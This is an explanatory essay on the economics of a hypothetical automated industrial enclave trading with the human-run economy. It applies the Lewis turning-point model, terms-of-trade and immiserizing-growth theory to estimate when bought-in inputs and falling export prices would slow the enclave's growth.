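# An automated industrial enclave trading with the human-run economy

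## What an automated industrial enclave is and why it would trade

An automated industrial enclave is a group of mines, power plants, factories and building firms in which AI-run machines do nearly all the work, and which uses most of its output to expand. None exists yet. The idea matters for growth forecasts because labor has always limited physical production. If a country's machinery doubled overnight, much of it would stand idle for lack of workers. An enclave would avoid this limit because it could build the machines that do its work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US accounts of what each industry buys from every other to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year.

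Binder assumes an automated sector that needs nothing from the rest of the economy. The first real one would almost certainly need to buy chips, bearings, motors, metals and machine tools from the legacy economy (the conventional, human-run economy around it), paying with its own products or investors' money. It would resemble a small, very fast-growing country trading with a large, slow-growing one. It is unclear how long it could keep growing this way before it had to make the purchased goods itself.

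A bought-in input is a good that the enclave needs for growth but does not yet make. The self-made share is the fraction of the enclave's inputs that it makes itself, which engineers who design self-copying machinery call closure. The import bill is what the enclave pays the legacy economy each year for bought-in inputs.

The self-made share is normally measured by value, which can understate how much an enclave depends on outside suppliers. Suppose a robot contains 400 kinds of parts. The enclave makes the 40 bulkiest, worth $9,000, and buys the other 360 for $1,000. Its self-made share is 90 percent by value but 10 percent by number of kinds, and the robot may not run if even one of the 360 is missing. So an enclave with a high self-made share can still be far from the "self-sufficient AI" that Ajeya Cotra describes in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an AI that could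 maintain and expand itself with no human labor.

### Why it would buy rather than make

Automation reaches some goods long before others. In electric-car manufacturing, machines can stack and bolt rigid conductors, but wiring harnesses still require people because robots handle limp materials badly. Even chips of 1980s quality need a couple of dozen exotic, ultra-pure chemicals, so an enclave that wanted to make its own chips would first have to build a chemical industry. A sector that automates unevenly will have gaps like these for years, and the quickest way to fill them is to buy from the human-run economy.

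The gaps are also numerous. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on AI in manufacturing, calls the infrastructure behind physical goods "almost invisible and unimaginably complex". The carmaker Audi, for example, relies on 1,535 direct suppliers in 45 countries, according to *Measuring the Input Rank in Global Supply Networks* (Rungi, Fattorini and Huremovic, 2020). One of them, the Italian brake maker Brembo, has 33 direct suppliers of its own. These include Garrett Motion, which also sells directly to Audi and to Bosch in Japan, another Audi supplier. An enclave that set out to replace Brembo would have to replace Brembo's suppliers too or buy from them, and it would face the same choice again with the suppliers of each company it replaced.

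Scale makes it even harder for an enclave to make all its own parts. A specialized supplier spreads the cost of its plant over many customers. An enclave that needs a few thousand seals of some type would have to build a whole seal plant and then leave it mostly idle. Doing the same for several hundred parts would leave a great deal of equipment mostly unused.

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* argues that the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself is the entire economy. Because nobody can duplicate the entire economy, the essay concludes that a self-copying workshop, which it calls the Autofac, should take inputs from the existing economy and keep them as few and as simple as possible. The same reasoning applies to a whole industrial sector.

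In AI 2027, a well-known scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of robot factories. In the scenario, a truly autonomous zone economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy speeds up this growth. The zones do not need to procure their own raw materials and energy until they are together as large as the human economy.

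### Graph or pipeline

All this assumes that one part of an economy can pull far ahead of the rest, which a common argument implies it cannot. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) sets out the argument, drawing on a model by the economist Benjamin Jones: if automation fully covers a share x of the economy, total output can rise to at most 1/(1 − x) times its old level.

To derive the formula, suppose an hour of work yields one unit of everything people buy, and machines can take over a share x of that hour. If machines cut the time for that share to almost nothing, a unit takes about 1 − x of an hour, so a full hour yields about 1/(1 − x) units. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so automating all of it would add about 2 percent to output. Cognitive labor is perhaps 30 percent, so automating all of it would add a little over 40 percent. Computer scientists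 use the same arithmetic in Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a program that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole program can run. According to the essay, the gains could be larger if AI also raises productivity in the industries it does not automate.

In January 2026 a manufacturing engineer published a reply arguing that the formula treats the economy as a pipeline, in which every stage must widen before more can flow through. In the engineer's view, the economy is a graph of processes, each of which needs the outputs of only certain others. One sector can therefore grow tenfold without farmers, lawyers and doctors having to produce ten times as much. The industrial revolution moved people from growing food to making goods instead of scaling up the farming economy in proportion. Where a labor shortage threatened to stop this shift, farm machinery freed more workers.

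On this view, a group of industries can therefore grow by itself if its members mostly supply one another. The engineer's example is automated mining joined to automated manufacturing, since robots need electricity, chips and raw materials but not daycare or dentists. How fast such a core could grow would depend on its supply of raw materials, the speed of its own machinery, and whatever it has to buy from the wider economy, for which the engineer's examples were semiconductors and rare earths. Binder similarly holds that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters does not affect how fast the industrial part can grow.

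A critic replied that industries are too interconnected for a group of them to separate easily. Almost any company, factory or airport needs concrete, steel and copper wire, or depends on something that does, usually through many supply chains at once. Everything is within about three supply-chain steps of these staples. To be self-sufficient, a group of industries would have to produce nearly all such staples at prices close to the outside world's. It would then be as large as a big country's economy and contain most sectors, so the 1/(1 − x) formula would apply inside it after all.

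The data support the critic on connectedness. Rungi and colleagues mapped 425 US industries from the official tables for 2002 and found 51,768 links between them, 29 percent of all possible links. The average path from one industry to another was 1.7 steps, and no group of industries was separate from the rest. Company records show a similar pattern. In *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data* (2026), 60 percent of firms belong to a single block in which a chain of sales leads from any firm to any other, typically in a few steps.

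But most of those links are small. When an economist took the US tables for the same year and ignored every purchase worth less than 1 percent of the buyer's spending on inputs, only 5,217 links remained, and the average distance rose to four steps. These links still carried about 80 percent of the value of all trade between industries, while the roughly nine in ten that were dropped carried the other fifth. Steel remains central even on this stricter count, with about 100 industries as substantial customers, so an enclave could hardly go without some supply of steel. The many small purchases make full independence hard, but they are also cheap to import, at least while the enclave is small.

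The engineer conceded that splitting off an independent core is hard and that the core would be very big, but replied that it would still be much smaller than the present economy. It would even be smaller than present manufacturing, which mostly makes consumer goods rather than machines that make machines. In the engineer's view, the 1/(1 − x) ceiling would apply at first and lift later, as the core closed its chains of dependence one by one. Some of the hardest links, including semiconductors, could be left until later. Another reply in the exchange distinguished the claim that most of the economy depends on staples, which is true, from the claim that most of the economy consists of making them, which looks false given how much of output is education, health care, tourism and retail. The critic accepted the distinction and added that the result would be a very boring country, with no fine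 cheese, wine or art, but stood by the estimate of size.

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. The formula limits total output, including services such as haircuts and surgery. The graph argument concerns tons of machinery, which could multiply many times over while national income, measured at market prices, rose far less. The two sides still disagree about the size of the smallest core that could do without imports, and neither has calculated it. An enclave that trades can start well below that size and buy the rest, provided that the legacy economy can deliver and the enclave can pay. The engineer therefore relies heavily on the edges, but mentions them without examining them much.

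### Ten billion dollars, doubling every year

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. Its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. For the enclave, the quantity is its stock of productive equipment. If that stock grows at a yearly rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3 percent, about 10 at 7 percent, and exactly one at 100 percent. People tend to underestimate repeated doubling. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, and each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones together.

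An enclave that starts with $10 billion of equipment, doubles it every year, and imports 10 percent of the value of each addition would add $10 billion of equipment in the first year and spend $1 billion on imports. More generally, if an enclave starts with equipment worth K, expands it by a fraction g each year, and makes a share s of the value of each addition itself, its import bill in year n is (1 − s) × g × K × (1 + g)ⁿ⁻¹. In this example, that is 2ⁿ⁻¹ billion dollars.

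| Year | Equipment at start of year | Added during the year | Import bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $160 billion | $16 billion |
| 8 | $1.28 trillion | $1.28 trillion | $128 billion |
| 11 | $10.24 trillion | $10.24 trillion | $1.02 trillion |

The 10 percent figure is an illustration, not an estimate, and the one-year doubling time is near the fastest anyone proposes for present technology. The example also leaves out spare parts and purchased materials for daily operation. It holds prices and the self-made share constant for a decade, though both would change in any real enclave.

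Even so, the example shows why importing is better at the start. Suppose the enclave refused to import and spent three years building plants for everything it lacked before it began to grow. It would give up three doublings and own $10 billion of equipment instead of $80 billion. The imports needed to avoid that delay would cost $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second and $4 billion in the third. A sensible owner would probably do both, importing now while building some of the missing plants.

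The example also shows why the enclave cannot keep buying the same share of what it uses as it grows. Raising the self-made share from 90 to 99 percent cuts the import bill to a tenth, but the enclave grows tenfold in 3.3 years, so this delays the trillion-dollar bill by only that long. To hold the bill at $1 billion a year, the enclave would have to halve its bought-in share every year, reaching about 0.01 percent in year 11.

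As the enclave's purchases grow from $1 billion to $1 trillion, they run into limits, including physical supply. In the first year, its orders are a small part of total demand. Later they approach the entire world output of some part or metal, and from then on the enclave can buy more of it only as fast as suppliers build new plants and mines. If the supply of an input grows by h a year, and h is far below g, the enclave must use less of that input per machine, make the input itself, or grow more slowly.

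Rising prices usually become a problem before supply runs out. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers in the early boom, making physical goods more expensive before they become cheaper. If the price of bought-in inputs tripled, the first-year purchases in the example would cost $3 billion instead of $1 billion. An enclave that earns well might be able to absorb that increase, but the increase in year 8, from $128 billion to $384 billion, would be much harder to absorb.

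The third limit is the ability to pay. Equipment that the enclave keeps earns no outside money. To add $10 billion of equipment in year 1, it makes $9 billion worth and buys $1 billion worth. Unless investors cover the purchase, it must also make $1 billion of goods to sell to the legacy economy. In year 11 alone, it would have to sell about $1 trillion of goods to customers whose incomes had grown by perhaps a few percent a year. Sales on that scale would probably push down the price of whatever it sold, worsening its terms of trade, which are the price of what it sells divided by the price of what it buys. If robots fell to half their price while chips doubled, the enclave would have to ship four times as many robots for each chip.

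## The Lewis model of growth on cheap inputs until a turning point

An enclave can buy all it wants at the going price only while its orders are small. Development economists have studied a similar limit in poor countries since the 1950s, with labor as the cheap input. *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (Lewis, 1954) describes how a small modern sector can keep growing by hiring from a large traditional one without raising wages, until the spare workers run out.

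### Constant wages and reinvested profits

Lewis divided a poor country's economy into two sectors. The capitalist sector consists of private or state-owned factories, mines and plantations that use machinery and hire workers for profit. The subsistence sector is mostly family farms, along with street traders, casual dockworkers and servants. It uses almost no capital and has more workers than it needs. If one of five brothers leaves a small farm, the other four can bring in the same harvest by working harder.

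A worker's marginal product, the output that would be lost if the worker left, is close to zero on such a farm. But the brothers share the harvest, so each eats a fifth of it, and none will leave for a wage worth less than that. A factory therefore has to pay about the average product of a farm worker plus a premium for moving, which Lewis put at 30 percent or more. At that wage more people want jobs than the factory can employ, so it can double its workforce without raising pay.

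Growth then comes from reinvested profits. Suppose each factory worker needs $1,000 of machinery, produces $500 of goods a year and earns $300. The owner keeps $200 per worker and can reinvest all of it to expand machinery and employment by 20 percent a year. The new workers also earn $300 and produce $500, so the sector grows by 20 percent again the next year. If labor were scarce and the wage rose to $400, profit would fall to $100 per worker and growth to 10 percent.

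Profits therefore take a rising share of national income. Lewis used this to explain how a country that saves 4 or 5 percent of its income comes to save 12 to 15 percent. Nearly all saving comes out of profits, so the saving rate rises with the profit share, without the rich becoming thriftier.

This kind of growth ends when capital catches up with the population. In Lewis's example, a country has to invest 3 percent of its income to employ 1 percent more people, so investing 12 percent creates jobs for 4 percent more people each year. Few populations grew faster than 2.5 percent a year, so the surplus of labor would eventually disappear.

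Growth can also end while there are still spare workers. Lewis was most interested in food, which factory workers eat but factories do not produce. If farm output stagnates while industry expands, food becomes more expensive, employers have to pay more to keep their workers fed, and profits shrink. Wages can also rise because fewer people share each harvest, because farmers adopt better seeds or irrigation, or because factory workers come to expect a better life.

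Ranis and Fei (1961), in *A Theory of Economic Development*, divided the process into three phases:

- In phase one, the people leaving the farms have a marginal product of zero. Farm output stays the same, so the food each of them used to eat is available to feed them in the city.
- In phase two, the people leaving had been producing something, though less than the customary wage. Farm output now falls, and there is less food per factory worker. Ranis and Fei call the start of this phase the shortage point. From there, the wage begins to rise in terms of factory goods.
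- In phase three, everyone still on the farms produces at least the customary wage. Landlords start bidding to keep their workers, and wages rise faster.

The cost of labor thus starts to rise before the surplus is gone, because something that the workers need has become scarce.

### What could act as the surplus

In a Lewis model of an automated enclave, purchased inputs such as bearings and motors take the place of labor, and their prices that of the wage. The human-run economy could supply more of these inputs in three ways without building new factories.

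Some factories have idle capacity. A bearing factory running at 80 percent of capacity can fill extra orders at about its usual price without reducing supply to other customers. Idle capacity is the closest match to the fifth brother on the farm.

A factory that works one or two shifts can also add another. The extra parts cost somewhat more, since night work is more expensive and machines wear out sooner. Plants that already run day and night, as chip plants do, can't increase output this way.

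Finally, existing users cut back when the price rises. A carmaker postpones a new model, or a farm keeps its old tractor for another year, and the enclave gets the parts. As in phase two, the rest of the economy loses some output. The amount freed depends on the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 20 percent price rise frees roughly 10 percent of what other users were buying.

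Beyond that surplus, the enclave has to outbid users who badly need the part or wait for new factories. Lewis's point about food applies here too, since spare capacity for making bearings is of no use without steel. The surplus can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the enclave. If the legacy economy booms, perhaps because it is adopting AI too, it puts its idle plant to use and other users release less.

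### Calculating the date

Let U be the amount of an input that the enclave buys in its first year. Let S be the surplus, meaning the most it could buy per year at close to the old price, including what it already buys. If the enclave grows at a continuous rate g and needs a fixed amount of the input per machine, its purchases after t years are U × e^(gt). The turning point T comes when these equal S:

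U × e^(gT) = S, so T = ln(S/U) / g

In this formula, g is a continuously compounded rate, so for an enclave that doubles every year it is ln 2, or about 0.69, rather than 1. If g is instead an ordinary yearly growth rate, ln(1 + g) replaces it in the formula.

Suppose the world makes 1 million precision gears of some type each year. Idle plant could add 150,000, extra shifts could add 200,000, and other users would give up 150,000 after a modest price rise. The surplus S is then 500,000 a year. If the enclave starts by buying U = 5,000 a year, S/U is 100. An enclave that doubles its purchases every year reaches the turning point after ln(100)/ln(2) = 6.6 years, and one that grows by 20 percent a year takes 25 years.

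| Surplus divided by initial use | 7% growth a year | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 years | 13 years | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 68 years | 25 years | 11 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 | 102 years | 38 years | 17 years | 10 years |

The size of the surplus has little effect on when a fast-growing enclave reaches its turning point. If the true surplus of gears were 1 million instead of 500,000, an enclave that doubles every year would reach the turning point exactly one year later. Even a poor estimate of the surplus can therefore date the turning point to within a year or two, provided the growth rate is right. The theory does not provide either number, and each input needs its own calculation. An enclave that buys 360 kinds of parts has 360 turning points. If its machines cannot run without all of them, the earliest turning point is the one that matters, and a calculation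 based on average supply would give a date that is too late.

The formula changes slightly if the surplus itself grows, at a continuous rate h:

T = ln(S/U) / (g − h)

If gear capacity and other users' needs both grow by 5 percent a year, so does the surplus. The enclave that doubles yearly then reaches its turning point after 7.1 years instead of 6.6, and the one growing by 20 percent a year reaches it after about 34 years instead of 25. If the surplus's growth rate, h, is as large as the enclave's growth rate, g, the enclave never reaches a turning point.

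Ranis and Fei derived the same relation for labor, with industrial employment in place of the enclave's purchases and population growth in place of h. In one calculation, meant for crowded countries such as India and Pakistan, they assumed that a fifth of the population is in industry at the start and that the population grows by 2.5 percent a year. Industrial employment would then have to grow by about 5 percent a year for the country to reach the turning point in 20 years, and by about 10 percent a year to reach it in five. They wanted countries to get there quickly because it marked the end of mass underemployment, whereas an enclave's owner would want to delay it.

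### Profit and growth after the turning point

In Lewis's model, wages rise and profits fall once the surplus labor runs out. Employers can avoid this for a while by bringing in foreign workers or investing in countries that still have surplus labor. An enclave could likewise turn to suppliers in other countries, unless it was already buying from all of them.

A rise in import prices slows the enclave's growth more when it imports a larger share of its equipment. Suppose again that the enclave doubles every year and imports 10 percent of each addition, and that its exports pay for those imports. Let p be the price of its imports relative to their starting price. Equipment that used to cost $1 now costs 0.9 + 0.1p dollars, so the yearly growth rate is 1 / (0.9 + 0.1p). If import prices triple, growth falls from 100 percent to 83 percent. If the enclave imported half of each addition, the same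 tripling would cut growth to 50 percent. Both results depend on the enclave's export prices not falling, and they might fall.

Higher prices alone would therefore slow a mostly self-supplied enclave only a little, but a physical limit on supply is far more serious. Suppose the enclave is buying every gear it can get, gear production is flat, and no machine works without gears. It can then add only a fixed number of machines each year. Its stock of equipment goes from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and 5 instead of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and its growth rate drops from 100 percent to 50, 33 and 25 percent. If gear production grows by 5 percent a year, the enclave's growth rate eventually falls to about 5 percent.

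The gear makers could charge enormous prices. By the formula above, import prices would have to rise about 190-fold before cost alone held the enclave to 5 percent growth. Most of the enclave's output would then go to its suppliers. Lewis recalled that the economist David Ricardo had a similar worry, that scarce land would let landlords take a growing share of the gains from growth. But the enclave would have a strong incentive to redesign its machines or make its own gears long before prices got that high.

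### Japan and China

Economists have tried to find the turning point in real wage data, with mixed success. In *Further Considerations on the Turning Point in the Japanese Economy (II)*, Minami compared farm wages in Japan with the marginal product of farm labor. If there is surplus labor, the wage should exceed the marginal product and not move with it. Minami estimated the marginal product by multiplying output per worker by 0.34, the estimated percentage rise in prewar farm output from 1 percent more labor.

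In almost every year studied before the Second World War, the wage was more than twice the marginal product. After the war the two were nearly equal. Between 1880 and 1919 the marginal product rose by 2.1 percent a year, but real wages stayed almost flat until about 1916. After the Second World War the two rose together. Minami concluded that Japan had not passed its turning point before the war. The result depends on the estimate of 0.34, which is uncertain, but a fairly large error would not change it. With the value of 0.41 that two other researchers found, prewar wages would still have been about 1.7 times the marginal product.

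An observer in 1920 could easily have concluded that Japan had run out of cheap labor. Workers had left farming in large numbers during the First World War boom, and real farm wages had begun to rise. But the exodus lasted only a few years, and wages fell again after 1930. After the Second World War, the farm workforce shrank by about 2 percent a year and was still shrinking two decades later. *Lewisian Turning Point in the Chinese Economy* puts the turning points at 1960 for Japan, 1967 for Taiwan and 1973 for South Korea.

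Economists could not even agree on whether China had reached the turning point. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2011), in *China Has Reached the Lewis Turning Point*, used their own wage surveys because they considered the official employment statistics too poor to settle this. They found that real wages had clearly risen since 2003, even in the slack seasons. A slack-season rise is stronger evidence of the turning point than a rise at harvest time, because farms need fewer people in slack months and any surplus workers should be easy to hire.

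Golley and Meng (2011), in *Has China run out of surplus labour?*, disagreed. They found some evidence that money wages for unskilled city workers rose between 2000 and 2009, but little sign that a shortage of such workers was the cause. The countryside still had many underemployed people on very low incomes, and official barriers kept many of them from migrating. *The puzzle of migrant labour shortage and rural labour surplus in China*, which draws on national household surveys from 2002 and 2007, concluded that labour shortage in the cities and surplus in the villages would probably coexist for some time.

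Both camps may have measured correctly. Wages show what employers have to pay, while a count of underemployed villagers shows how many people could work elsewhere if they were able to move. For an enclave, S should include only the inputs that can reach it. Spare capacity at a factory under an export ban, or at one whose parts have not passed the enclave's quality tests, does not delay the turning point.

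### Inputs that factories can make more of

The surplus labor in Lewis's model consisted of people who already existed, so employers could use it up but could not order more. Bearings and chips are manufactured, so a high price leads suppliers to build more capacity, and the price may fall again after a few years. An enclave could go through several shortages of the same part, each easing as suppliers add capacity.

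Lewis did discuss an input like this, skilled labor, which he called a "quasi-bottleneck" because anyone with enough capital can train more welders and engineers, though with some delay. Bought-in inputs are more like this skilled labor than like Lewis's farmhands. He also noted that capitalists who invest in their own plantations as well as in factories need not depend on peasants for food. Similarly, an enclave that starts making its own gears no longer depends on outside gear makers.

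Lewis could treat the delay as minor because the economies he had in mind grew slowly. If new capacity takes three years to build, demand growing by 4 percent a year will be about 12 percent higher when the capacity is ready, while demand that doubles every year will be eight times its starting level. To prevent a shortage in the second case, suppliers would have to start building when the enclave was using only an eighth of the surplus, at which point prices would hardly have moved.

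They would also have to believe that the orders would keep coming. Lewis's theory doesn't address this because its cheap input is peasant labor, which no one has to decide to produce. A gear maker planning a new factory has to consider how long the enclave will remain a customer. If the factory takes ten years to pay for itself and the enclave expects to make its own gears in five, the gear maker may reasonably decide not to build it, even if it has plenty of orders now.

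## Terms of trade when one side grows much faster

The Lewis model is about the price of what the enclave buys. How much the enclave can buy also depends on what customers will pay for its own goods, unless investors cover the difference. A seller that doubles its output every year eventually has to cut its prices to find enough buyers. Lower prices would slow the enclave's growth and could in some cases leave it poorer.

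### Why export prices fall

Suppose the enclave exports steel. While it supplies 5 percent of the market, it can double its sales at almost the old price, because a small price cut makes rivals close the mills that are most expensive to run. Once it supplies half the market, another doubling would drive out every other producer. After that, it can sell more only if customers use more steel, and they will do so only if steel gets much cheaper.

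The price elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which the enclave's sales rise when its price falls by 1 percent. For a seller with market share m,

η = (d + (1 − m) × r) / m

Here d is the elasticity of demand for the whole market, and r is the percentage by which rivals cut production when the price falls by 1 percent. If d and r are both 1, η is 39 when the enclave has 5 percent of the market, 3 when it has half, and 1 when it is the only seller. An enclave that doubles its exports every year would go from 5 percent of the market to half in a little over three years.

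If the enclave has also used up its suppliers' spare capacity by then, its import prices rise while its export prices fall, and both changes worsen its terms of trade.

### How fast export revenue can grow

Economists often write the demand for a country's exports as

Q = A × P^(−η) × Y^ε

Q is the quantity sold, P its price, Y the income of the legacy economy and A a constant. The income elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when customers' incomes rise by 1 percent and prices stay the same. Solving for the price gives P = (A × Y^ε / Q)^(1/η). Revenue is P × Q, or

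R = A^(1/η) × Y^(ε/η) × Q^(1 − 1/η)

If export volume grows at a continuous rate x and legacy income at a rate y, revenue grows at

x(1 − 1/η) + εy/η

For exports that double every year, x is 0.69. The table assumes that the legacy economy grows at 0.03 a year and that ε is 1. Its last column gives the time until exports would take up the enclave's whole output, if they start at a tenth of that output and must pay for imports that also double every year.

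| η | Growth of export price | Growth of export revenue | Years until exports take all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.66 | 0.03 | no volume is enough |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.36 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −0.17 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 10 | −0.07 | 0.62 | 31 |

When η is 1, the fall in price cancels every increase in volume, and revenue grows only as fast as customers' incomes. When η is 2, revenue grows at about half the rate of output. To keep its purchases growing at 0.69 a year, the enclave would have to increase its exports at a rate x that satisfies x/2 + 0.015 = 0.69. This gives an x of about 1.35, which means almost quadrupling exports every year. Since output grows at only 0.69, the exported share of output would grow at 0.66 a year and rise from a tenth to the whole in ln(10)/0.66, or about 3.5 years.

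This assumes that import prices stay constant. Suppose instead that the enclave has become the main buyer of its inputs, that suppliers deliver 2 percent more for every 1 percent rise in price, and that their capacity grows at 0.03 a year. If the enclave's revenue grew at 0.36 a year, the quantity of inputs it could buy would then grow at only 0.25 a year.

An enclave that exported all its output would have nothing left to expand with, so its growth would slow well before that point. The enclave in the earlier example starts with $10 billion of equipment, can double it in a year, and imports a tenth of each addition. The next table shows what happens to it if η is 2, the legacy economy does not grow, and the enclave never learns to make the imported parts. Equipment values in the table are at starting prices.

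| Year | Equipment if export prices hold | Equipment if η is 2 | Growth that year if η is 2 | Share of output exported if η is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | $40 billion | $38 billion | 82% | 26% |
| 5 | $160 billion | $120 billion | 61% | 45% |
| 7 | $640 billion | $295 billion | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | $5.12 trillion | $797 billion | 30% | 73% |

The enclave's losses are small in the first few years but grow large later. An imported gear costs the enclave about seven times as much of its own output in year 5 as in year 1, and about 24 times as much in year 10. Long before then, the enclave would be better off making its own gears, even very inefficiently.

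### When growth makes the seller poorer

Growth can make a country poorer if it lowers the price of the country's exports relative to its imports far enough, much as a bumper harvest can earn farmers less than a poor one. Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, works out when this happens in a model with two countries, two goods and full employment, where only one country grows. He finds the fall in the terms of trade that would exactly cancel that country's gain from growth. If the country would still want more imports at those terms than the rest of the world offers, the relative price of imports has to rise further, and growth makes the country poorer.

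In slightly different notation, this happens if

(C/M) × a + (H/M) × b + c + η < 1

M is the quantity of the foreign good that the country imports, H the quantity it makes at home, and C the total it uses. The other terms are:

- a, the percentage by which the country cuts its use of the good when the price rises by 1 percent, leaving aside the effect of being poorer;
- b, the percentage by which home producers expand when the price rises by 1 percent;
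- c, the value of extra home production of the good that comes with each extra dollar of productive capacity, at unchanged prices.

Neither a nor b can be negative, so the inequality can hold only if foreign demand is inelastic (η is below 1) or if growth shrinks the home industry that competes with imports (c is negative). The second condition can arise in a standard trade model when a country gains workers but no land, because its labor-intensive industry expands and draws resources away from farming.

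For an enclave that makes none of its bought-in inputs before or after it grows, H and c are zero and C equals M, so the condition simplifies to a + η < 1. If the enclave cannot redesign its machines to use fewer of these inputs, a is also zero, and growth impoverishes it whenever η is below 1. Bhagwati assumed that the outside world does not grow. With legacy growth of 0.03, the revenue formula gives a slightly lower limit on η, 0.96.

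Growth could hurt an enclave with a small gear workshop of its own even at a higher η. The enclave might close the workshop and use the machines to build robots, which it is better at making. If home gear production fell by 30 cents for each extra dollar of capacity, c would be −0.3. Growth could then make the enclave poorer at any η below 1.3, provided a and b were close to zero.

But a single owner would avoid this by holding back some robots, because selling fewer brings in more money when η is below 1. Bhagwati's *Optimal Policies and Immiserizing Growth* (1969) makes the equivalent point for countries, which can avoid the loss by setting the right tariff. Impoverishment therefore requires competing sellers, each of whom gains by selling more even though they lose as a group. These could be dozens of robot makers within one enclave, or rival enclaves in the United States and China.

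Export limits help much less when revenue growth merely slows. A seller earns the most by charging twice its cost if η is 2, or a third more than its cost if η is 4. Moving to that price raises profit once, and revenue then grows according to the formula again, at 0.36 a year if η is 2 and volume doubles yearly.

### Falling prices as diminishing returns

When η is above 1, growth in exports still raises revenue, but revenue grows more slowly than output. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, built a theory of world growth on this effect. In their model, factories have no diminishing returns, so a country that didn't trade could keep growing at its own rate forever. When countries specialize in different goods and trade them, a country that invests faster than the rest sells more of its goods on the world market and gets a lower price for them. Its return on investment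 falls, and it invests less, until it grows no faster than the others, though a high saving rate still leaves it permanently richer.

Their equation for a country's income has the same form as the revenue formula above with ε equal to 1. The formula also shows why growth rates converge, since export prices stop falling only when x equals εy. For the enclave, that means growing 3 percent a year instead of 100 percent.

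The evidence for the effect is suggestive. Across 79 countries between 1965 and 1985, Acemoglu and Ventura found no simple relationship between growth and the terms of trade. They argue that better technology can raise both a country's growth and its export prices, which hides the tendency of growth from investment to lower those prices. To isolate growth that comes from investment alone, they relied on the fact that countries that start out poor for their level of schooling and health tend to invest and catch up quickly. They estimated that when such growth was 1 percentage point faster, a country's terms of trade worsened by about 0.6 percentage points more a year. This implies an η of about 2.6, at which the enclave's revenue would grow at 0.44 a year. They advise caution because the sample is small and comparisons between countries have well-known problems. When they left out five oil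 exporters, the estimate barely changed but became less certain. Applying it to an enclave that grows about 60 percentage points faster than its customers is a big extrapolation.

The theory's result also depends on the assumption that every country spends a fixed share of its costs on traded goods. As that share approaches zero, the diminishing returns disappear. An enclave that can make a missing part at a tolerable cost would therefore not slow all the way to 3 percent, because its growth would fall only until making the part became cheaper than importing it.

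Forecasts of automated growth tend to leave out the terms-of-trade effect. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, the sequel to Binder's estimate of doubling times, gives maximum growth rates of 0.53 to 0.71 a year for an automated US economy. It assumes that net exports stay at their present level and that the economy reinvests all additional output at home, so it never has to find foreign buyers for more goods.

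### Raw materials and manufactures

The best-known historical claim about worsening terms of trade, the Prebisch-Singer thesis, concerns kinds of goods rather than growth rates. *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye, 2003) defines it as a long-run fall in the price of raw materials relative to manufactured goods. Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer both published the thesis in English in May 1950.

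Prebisch (1950), in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, relied on British import and export prices. In 1936–38, a given quantity of raw materials bought 36 percent fewer manufactured goods than in 1876–80. The figures are not adjusted for improvements in the quality of manufactured goods, as Prebisch acknowledged, so they probably overstate the decline.

Prebisch was puzzled that raw materials had come to buy fewer manufactured goods, because productivity had apparently risen faster in industry. In one of his examples, productivity rises by 20 percent on farms and in mines and by 60 percent in factories. If prices followed costs, raw materials should then buy 17 percent more manufactured goods. Prebisch argued that factory workers won raises in booms and resisted cuts in slumps, which kept manufactured goods expensive. Workers on plantations and in mines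 were poorly organized, so their incomes were cut more.

In this history, the industrial countries advanced faster and their terms of trade improved, so the faster-advancing side does not always lose. But an automated enclave would have almost no workers to claim the savings from lower costs as higher wages, and its owners could keep those savings as profit only if they faced little competition. The enclave's human-run suppliers, with their unions and specialized products, look more like Prebisch's industrial countries.

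Later tests of the thesis have had mixed results. In *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (2010), Harvey, Kellard and colleagues studied the prices of 25 commodities, using data from as early as the seventeenth century, and found a significant downward trend in 11 of them over all or part of the period. In *Long-Run Commodity Prices, Economic Growth, and Interest Rates* (2017), they found a downward trend, with breaks, in an overall price index for the whole industrial age. The starting date matters a lot. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, reports a modest upward trend in the real prices of a broad set of 42 commodities since 1950.

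A long decline in metal prices would help an enclave that sells machines and buys metals, but not much. Even the fall that Prebisch described averages less than 1 percent a year, while the enclave's export prices fall by 28 percent a year in the example with an η of 2.

### New products, new markets and cheaper inputs

Fast-growing countries have often avoided the price cuts that the simple formula predicts. In *Differences In Income Elasticities and Trends in Real Exchange Rates*, the economist Paul Krugman described a "45-degree rule", under which countries that grow faster also appear to face a higher income elasticity of demand for their exports, so their inflation-adjusted exchange rates drift much less than one would expect. *Growth, Expansion of Markets, and Income Elasticities in World Trade* later developed and tested a more general model that includes the rule as a special case.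 For the enclave, export prices would hold steady if ε equaled x/y, which is 23. That is implausible, because buyers would have to purchase 23 percent more robots when their income rose by 1 percent. A more plausible reading of the rule is that fast growers keep adding new kinds of exports, which appear in the statistics as strong demand for the old ones.

The revenue formula can allow for this. If the number of distinct products grows at a rate n, revenue grows at

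x(1 − 1/η) + (n + εy)/η

To keep prices from falling, n has to be 0.66, so the number of products must nearly double every year. An enclave that began with 10 products would need about 270 after five years and more than 7,000 after ten. The new products would have to be different enough that customers buy them in addition to the old ones.
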